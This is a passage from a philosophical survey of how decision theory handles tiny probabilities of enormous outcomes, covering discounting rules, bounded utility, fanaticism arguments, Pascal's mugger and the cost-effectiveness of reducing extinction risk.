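These arguments don't rule out a better procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore. But Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that finding one is unlikely to help, because any precise procedure faces the same dilemma as shifting thresholds.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows how fanatical verdicts and circular preferences arise. Tail discounting leads to the fanatical verdicts. Suppose an agent already has a 50% chance of a prize worth $10 billion to her, and someone offers to raise it by 1 in a million. The increase falls far from either tail of the range of outcomes, so she counts it and will give up about $10,000 for it. She would give up any amount for the same increase if the prize were large enough. Yet if she had started with no chance of the prize, she would have considered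 a 1 in a million chance worthless.

This matters because most real long shots are small changes to middling probabilities. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning already, and one vote raises it very slightly. People who find it fanatical to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one will probably feel the same about giving it up for a tiny increase in a chance they already have. Tail discounting rules out only the first kind of trade, which is less common.

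Tarsney also describes a rule, quantile discounting, that handles both cases. The agent orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options position by position. If one option is better over only a small enough part of the range, she ignores that advantage, however large it is. The rule stops her from giving up a sure good for a tiny increase in any probability, but it makes her preferences circular.

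Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, the agent ignores advantages that cover 1 in 1,000 of the range, and she starts with $1,001 in every state. Someone offers her an extra dollar in 999 of the states in exchange for losing $1,000 in the other one. She accepts because she ignores the loss, and she then accepts the same deal for each of the other states. After 1,000 trades, she has gained $999 and lost $1,000 in every state, which leaves her with $1,000 for certain. Although she preferred to make each trade, she prefers her original $1,001 to the result.

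This is close to Isaacs's argument, and the problem extends beyond quantile discounting. Tarsney proves that any rule that always forbids giving up a large enough sure improvement for a small enough change in probability must either allow circular preferences or violate one of two very modest assumptions. The first is that for any outcome, a better one is possible. The second is that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain.

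A discounter could accept circular preferences if the circles were long enough. With a threshold of 1 in 10^15, completing a circle would take at least 10^15 trades, so nobody would exploit her in practice. Tarsney thinks this makes circular preferences less bad, but he still considers them a serious drawback. He prefers to say that an agent may have no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot. She can then turn down long shots for as long as her earlier choices allow, and stop before she completes a circle.

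### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Another approach uses abnormality, rather than low probability, to decide which possibilities can be ignored. Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes that an agent may ignore states that would be sufficiently abnormal given her evidence. A state is abnormal to the extent that it would need more explanation if it were true than if it were false. The agent may also take abnormal states into account and maximise expected utility in the usual way.

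On this view, the agent in the two-million-ticket lottery is apparently not allowed to ignore the fatal ticket, because some ticket has to be drawn and drawing the fatal one needs no more explanation than drawing any other. For the same reason, every result counts in Pruss's number game. But Martin Smith's rule then seems not to help with the St Petersburg game, since a long run of tails from a fair coin needs no more explanation than any other sequence of the same length. His rule is better suited to the case of a stranger who claims to have magic powers.

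Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson make three objections to the rule. The first is that it violates dominance, because an agent may be indifferent between two options that differ only in an abnormal state. Martin Smith says he could accept this result or use ordinary expected utility to break ties. Tiebreaking works better here than it did with the $10 and $100 prizes, because the agent ignores the same states whichever option she is considering.

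They also object that the rule lets people ignore dangers they could easily prevent, such as early Lyme disease, which may have no symptoms. Martin Smith replies that what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. Someone booking a trip may reasonably ignore the possibility that they have Lyme disease if they have no symptoms and know of no tick bite. If they then find a bite, ignoring that possibility may no longer be reasonable.

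The third objection is that some dangers are too severe to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is radon, a radioactive gas that building materials usually release only in tiny amounts. Martin Smith answers that a high level in one sample is not abnormal just because average levels are low, although it would be abnormal if tests had found that sample safe. He accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extreme dangers. For instance, a shopper choosing between two supermarkets need not consider that one route carries a slightly higher risk of hitting a diplomat's car and causing a nuclear war.

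These are good answers to the particular examples, but they depend on judgements about how much explanation something needs, and how much is too much. The second judgement requires another threshold, and Martin Smith doesn't say where it should be. His rule avoids Kosonen's money pump as described above, because nothing about the draw or the long shot is abnormal. But it may not avoid every pump of this kind, because after one surprising event, an agent may have to count possibilities that she ignored when she made her plans.

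### When the evidence is too coarse

In an essay, the research organisation Rethink Priorities defends a rule based on the limits of evidence. It distinguishes known chances, such as those of a fair coin, from probabilities that express uncertainty about how the world works. Nobody has the evidence to estimate the probability that a mugger has magic powers as exactly as the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Rethink Priorities argues that when the evidence can't distinguish one tiny probability from another, people may sometimes round them down to zero.

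This makes the threshold less arbitrary, since it depends on how precise the agent's evidence is. The same principles of rational choice hold above and below the threshold, but below it the agent lacks the information to apply them.

This justification does not cover the St Petersburg game, where the player knows every probability exactly. Anyone who relies on it needs another reason to refuse to pay a fortune to play. The argument for rounding down to zero also has a gap. If an agent can't tell from the evidence whether a probability is 1 in a trillion or 1 in a quadrillion, she has reason to doubt any exact figure, including zero. With a large enough prize, even the lower probability would justify paying the mugger, so she needs a further reason to treat it as zero.

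## If tiny probabilities count, must we pay Pascal's mugger and back long shots against extinction?

Someone can reject every rule for discounting small probabilities without becoming a fanatic. Maximising expected utility leads to fanaticism only if utility has no upper limit. If utility is bounded, an agent can give every outcome its full probability and still refuse the mugger, because no prize is good enough to make up for such long odds.

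### A ceiling on utility

Suppose Pascal's utility can never exceed a million times the value of his wallet. He gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of delivering, so the offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of the wallet, however many happy days the mugger promises. Isaacs's argument doesn't apply to this Pascal, because he would count the fatal ticket in every offer of the two-million-ticket lottery. He also satisfies Independence, so he avoids the money pump that works on tail discounters.

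The ceiling has to be low enough, though. If it were a quintillion times the value of the wallet, a large enough promise would persuade Pascal to pay.

But a low ceiling also causes a problem. Kosonen points out that with bounded utility, saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any number, however large, with a probability of almost one. For example, let the utility of saving n people be n/(n + 1,000,000), which approaches 1 as n grows. Saving a billion people for certain has a utility of about 0.9990. A 99.9% chance of saving all eight billion people on Earth has an expected utility of about 0.9989. An agent with this utility function would let seven billion people die to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of saving nobody. Replacing the million in the formula with a larger number only moves the problem to larger populations.

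### A chain of attractive trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has to accept something of this kind. Their argument begins with the devil's offers to the woman on her deathbed, which they present as tickets for extra years of life.

| Trades accepted | Extra years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
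| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | about 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. There are three ways out:

- **Recklessness:** the last ticket really is better, because a large enough prize can make up for any odds.
- **Timidity:** she should refuse one of the trades. At some point, no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
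- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Recklessness is nearly the same thesis as fanaticism. Theories that bound utility are timid, and so is a discounter who stops trading at her threshold. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods, but they are not inclined to give up transitivity either.

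### What happened in the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) accepts recklessness. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would choose the malaria charity, but Wilkinson gives this intuition little weight because people reason badly about low probabilities. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

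The argument he considers strongest concerns value that nobody can now affect, such as the welfare of people in the ancient Indus Valley. An agent who cares about the total value of the world has to include those lives, but she doesn't know how good they were. Suppose she rejects fanaticism. For some sure gain and some tiny probability, she never prefers the long shot, however large its prize. The argument then runs as follows:

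1. If she knew exactly how much value the Indus Valley contained, she would not prefer the long shot. This holds for every amount she might discover.
2. In fact, she is very uncertain about the amount. For any total the world might reach, the sure gain makes the difference only if everything else falls just short of that total. If the long shot succeeds, its enormous prize can make up a much larger shortfall.
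3. When her uncertainty is spread widely enough, and in the right way, the long shot therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching every total and a better chance of reaching some. By stochastic dominance, she must prefer it.
4. So she must prefer the long shot now, even though she knows that enough archaeology would make her drop this preference, whatever she dug up.

Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection, after the study of India's history and culture. Someone with bounded utility can escape it by denying the first step, because a sure gain adds less utility when the world already contains a lot of value. But then her choice between two charities may depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago, which Wilkinson thinks is even worse.

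### A ticket with no fair price

Isaacs, who argued against discounting in 2016, has also challenged the preferences that lead to fanaticism. Russell and Isaacs's *Infinite Prospects* (2020) describes Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Someone in Long Beach offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game in exchange for hers. The round trip costs $50, so the trade looks worthwhile. On arrival she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so by following her preferences at each step she is certain to do worse than if she had stayed at home.

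Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, shows that any fanatic can face a similar problem. Given a first prize, there is a second so good that the fanatic prefers a 1 in 4 chance of it to the first for certain, a third so good that she prefers a 1 in 8 chance of it to the second for certain, and so on. A coin game that awards these prizes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is worth more to her than any prize it can award.

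Lin therefore has a preference that she would abandon whatever she learned, which is what Wilkinson finds irrational in people who reject fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the general principle behind the Indology objection is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a restricted version can still support it. Barrett similarly argues that some arguments for fanaticism don't affect the more plausible moderate views, while others cause trouble for fanatics too. This greatly weakens the Indology objection. If both sides violate the principle, it gives no reason to prefer either, and the fanatic has to explain why only the restricted version matters.

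A fanatic could reply that games with infinitely many possible outcomes are special, and that even a rational agent may sometimes do worse in them than she could have. Russell and Isaacs answer that a main reason to accept expected utility theory in finite cases is that it stops people from choosing worse plans just because they gain information. The same reason applies to Lin. They don't conclude that utility must be bounded. Bounded utility would protect Lin, but so would a weaker condition that rules out endless sequences of prizes in which each is at least twice as good as the last, and that still allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another.

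### Between the extremes

Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots but rules out both extremes. The coin game rules out full fanaticism, and his earlier result about circular preferences rules out always refusing to trade large sure improvements for tiny changes in probability. An agent between these extremes may have bounded utility with any ceiling, or no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot, provided that her choices over time don't leave her with something worse than she could have had.

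On this view, Pascal may refuse the mugger, but someone with a high enough ceiling may pay him. Like Nicholas J.J. Smith's permission to ignore tiny probabilities, this view doesn't show that paying is a mistake, but it lets Pascal refuse without ignoring any probability.

### The risk of extinction and the chance of changing it

Long shots at preventing human extinction have the same structure as the mugger's offer, but people take them much more seriously. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, giving 10^16 lives of about a century each. A 1 in 100 million chance of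 saving 10^16 lives saves a hundred million in expectation.

That probability is far below the thresholds of Buffon (1 in 10,000) and Condorcet (1 in 144,768), but about 20 million times higher than Monton's. However, it measures how much someone's efforts change the risk, and the risk itself may be large. Kosonen reports that in 2020 Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, including a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI whose goals conflict with people's. Tarsney cites a survey in which the median expert put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 1%, which is still a hundred times Buffon's threshold.

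A single donor can change the risk only very slightly. In a deliberately cautious calculation, Tarsney takes the 1% figure and assumes that a tenth of it comes from biotechnology and that spending $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the biotechnology risk. Each dollar then reduces the risk of extinction by about 4 in 10^17. If humanity's survival would allow 10^17 future lives, a dollar saves four lives in expectation, while public health charities need about $3,500 to save one.

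The number of future lives is the weakest part of this calculation. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction in every century, it would last only about a hundred more centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, that makes 10^12 lives, and saving one would cost $25,000. Tarsney replies that the danger may be temporary, and that it would be overconfident to give this a probability below 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of the longer future lowers the cost to about $250 per life. The case for spending the money can therefore depend on both a small probability that the future is vast and a tiny probability that the money makes a difference.

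Bounded utility doesn't necessarily favour the malaria charity either. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, total utility is likely to end up near its upper bound, where saving one more life adds almost nothing. Extinction could eliminate most of the available utility, so a tiny reduction in its probability may be worth more than saving that life.

### Can a discounter ignore the far future?

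Kosonen considers three ways in which discounting might undermine longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are on the far future. One is that extinction is too unlikely to count. She replies that the risk over the next century is above any reasonable threshold. A discounter could get below the threshold by dividing extinction into many outcomes, such as an asteroid strike between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon. A 10% risk spread evenly over a decade becomes almost 90,000 hourly risks of about 1 in 900,000 each, and Buffon would ignore them all. Dividing extinction this way repeats the mistake of counting each fatal lottery ticket separately. Tail discounting avoids that mistake, and it doesn't ignore extinction if there are non-negligible chances of both better and worse outcomes.

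A discounter might instead ignore speculative futures, such as those with space settlement or digital minds, and argue that the remaining futures contain too few lives for the far future to dominate. Kosonen concludes that they would contain enough. One of the more conservative estimates she cites is 10^14 future lives, which still makes Bostrom's reduction in risk worth a million lives.

The remaining argument, that one person's chance of preventing extinction is negligible even if the risk is not, is much harder for someone with Buffon's threshold to dismiss. Kosonen tests it with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems can fire at it for a small cost. Each has a negligible chance of hitting it, but together they will probably succeed. With 50,000 systems that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance, for instance, the chance of at least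 one hit is about 92%. But if all the operators follow Buffon and ignore their own chances, none of them will fire.

Kosonen answers by considering the difference people can make collectively. This gets the operators to fire, but it groups the choices of strangers as well as those of a single person, and it can give odd advice. Suppose an operator counts only the systems that will actually fire. If all the others fire, the group is likely to succeed, so she should join in, although the chance that her shot is the only one to hit is about 1 in 240,000. If nobody else fires, her chance of saving the world rises to 1 in 20,000, yet she holds back because she is now the whole group and ignores a chance that small. An expected utility maximiser avoids this problem because she compares her own chance of saving everyone with what she would give up by firing.

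### How uncertainty about the past affects donors

Tarsney applies the reasoning behind the Indology objection to real donations. Nobody knows how much value the world has contained so far. Estimates of how many humans have ever lived are uncertain by billions, and the welfare of past animals is far more uncertain. With this much background uncertainty, a long shot at a vast prize can stochastically dominate a sure gain. If the background distribution has the right shape, this happens roughly when the chance of the prize exceeds the sure gain divided by the distribution's interquartile range, the width of its middle half.

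Suppose this range is equivalent to 100 trillion human lives. A donor who can save one life for $3,500 should then prefer the long shot if the same money buys more than a 1 in 100 trillion chance of securing a vast future. Tarsney assumes a 1 in 100 chance that a surviving humanity achieves most of its potential. On his cautious figures, $3,500 then buys a chance of about 1 in 700 trillion, which is too small. If, more optimistically, $100 billion reduces the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, $3,500 buys a chance of about 1 in 290 billion, which is large enough. Tarsney thinks the long shot is probably the better choice. If so, even people with bounded utility should choose it, as should tail discounters who use the ignored outcomes to break ties.

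The result depends on adding up value impartially across the whole world, including the past, so it barely applies to a donor who cares only about the difference she makes. It also doesn't require every precaution against extinction. There is a tiny chance that any one of us is carrying an undetected pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If the stakes are high enough, an expected value maximiser might have to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney thinks the chance is probably too small, compared with the burden, for stochastic dominance to require this, so people who don't maximise expected value may still go to restaurants.

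### The mugger and the researcher

By the same calculation, Pascal should pay the mugger. Suppose he counts everyone's happy days equally and his wallet is worth one of them. If the background range is 100 trillion lives, he should pay whenever the chance of a vast enough prize is above about 1 in 3 quintillion. The mugger's chance, at 1 in 10 quadrillion, is around 300 times higher. To treat the mugger differently from the researcher, Pascal needs to consider where the probabilities come from and what else he could do with the money.

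Researchers can track asteroids, test vaccines and revise estimates that turn out to be wrong. The mugger offers only his word, and Pascal has no way to check his estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal still shouldn't replace it with zero because, as Kosonen notes, someone who starts at zero could never change his mind, even if the mugger showed him the magic. But the probability could be far lower than Pascal's guess, and it may fall further as the mugger promises more. Pascal also has little reason to think that paying is more likely to bring about some other enormous good than refusing is.

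Even if Pascal accepts the mugger's odds, he can probably find a better long shot. Kosonen discusses Dylan Balfour's case of a stranger in a pub who says that a brewery is developing a vaccine against a disease that will soon make the Earth uninhabitable. The brewery needs £2 for its electricity bill, the stranger says, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. Kosonen agrees that the money would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk. It would also do more good there than with Bostrom's mugger. If biosecurity spending saves four lives per dollar, one dollar is worth more than 100,000 happy days in expectation, while the mugger's offer is worth 100 happy days. An expected value maximiser should therefore keep the wallet and donate the money.

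However, the mugger, unlike a research programme, can raise his offer as much as he likes. If utility is unbounded, some promise will eventually have higher expected utility than the research, unless the probability that he keeps his promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Some research projects also deserve no better treatment than the mugger. Wilkinson is willing to fund the positronium research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish that chance from one a trillion times smaller.
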